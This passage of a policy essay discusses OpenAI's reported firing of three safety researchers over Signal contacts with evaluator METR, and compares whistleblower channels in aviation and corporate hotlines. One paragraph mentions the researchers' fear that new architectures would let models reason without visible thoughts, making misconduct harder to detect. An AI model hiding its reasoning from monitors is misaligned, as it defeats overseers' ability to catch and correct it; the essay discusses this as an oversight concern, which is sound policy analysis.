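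The public still doesn't know what information the three allegedly mishandled or who received it. Even its general subject is uncertain, since The Wall Street Journal describes a suspected leak about model designs, while Bloomberg, as cited in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), reports that at least some of the information concerned OpenAI's infrastructure. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and METR has declined to comment on the firings. It is also unclear whether the committee looked into the dismissals after receiving the letter.

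The timing and the researchers' jobs make their suspicion understandable, but an investigation into a real leak would also have led to people who talked to outsiders. Both explanations could be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against someone who hadn't criticised its plans. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that most outside commentators believe the researchers, but accepts that OpenAI could have legal and ethical reasons for not publishing its evidence. Those reasons would not have stopped OpenAI from explaining the charges to the researchers in private, which they say it never properly did.

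### When safety concerns involve secrets

The researchers probably had no legal protection for talking to outside evaluators. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI quoted by Nolan, says California law protects employees who go to the government or report internally, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. One reason to agree is that such protection would let any employee pick a friendly nonprofit and give it a trade secret.

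Unlike other outsiders, an evaluator invited by the company already has its agreement to learn about its systems. Employees need to know what they may tell the evaluator. If the rules are vague and the penalty is dismissal, a sensible employee will say less than the rules allow, and the evaluator will miss things the company never meant to hide. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's fear that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

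Anthropic has at least given its staff a written rule. According to The Wall Street Journal, when Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff employee-like access, it told its own staff that they should share information with METR, except in categories such as model architectures, which it said had a high risk of leaking. This is much better than leaving employees to guess, because withholding information is no longer the safe choice on most subjects.

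But the exception covers the subject that worried the OpenAI researchers. They feared that new architectures would let models reason without writing their thoughts down, which would make misconduct harder to detect. A company can have a strong commercial reason to keep such a design secret from evaluators who have an equally strong reason to know about it. One solution would be to let employees take architectural concerns to a few vetted evaluators who work only on the company's premises, or to a technical adviser who answers to the board's safety committee. Objections would then reach someone other than the executives who chose the design, and the secret would stay within a small group.

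The dispute over Signal is similar. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in a record of what its employees tell outsiders, and disappearing messages destroy that record. They also make it harder for an honest employee to prove their innocence. Korbak, however, calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Few employees would use the channel to criticise OpenAI managers if those managers could read every message to an evaluator. The evaluator could instead keep the messages and release them only to an agreed third party if someone alleged a leak.

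### Do people use protected channels?

The public evidence from AI companies consists of a few cases, most of them discouraging. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* relays the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024. He says human resources officially warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said it fired him over a leak, which he disputes. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. SB 53 has since given some of them part of what they asked for, but there seem to be no public figures on how often employees use its channel.

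Other industries offer better evidence. American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report safety problems to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, doesn't learn who they are. It also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports, so people evidently will report their own mistakes if the recipient can't punish them and the report offers some protection. Flying became safer for many reasons, so the number of reports doesn't prove that the system prevented accidents.

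In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined more than a million reports that employees of American companies made through internal hotlines. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. The hotlines may have helped managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may simply encourage more reporting. In either case, a board shouldn't treat a rise in reports as a sign that the company is getting worse, or a year without any as good news.

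External reporting can also work, but it often damages the employee's career. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the named employees who exposed a fraud, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference suggests that rewards encourage people to come forward, although health care differs from other industries in other ways. SB 53 lets courts award legal fees to employees who win a retaliation case, but it offers no reward for reporting.

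Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He is hardly a neutral source, and people who are afraid are more likely to confide in him than people who are not. An anonymous staff survey, like the one suggested in the EU's code, would provide better evidence. The Safety and Security Committee could also test the channel by having someone submit a realistic but fictional warning, then recording how long it took to reach the directors and what it contained when they received it.
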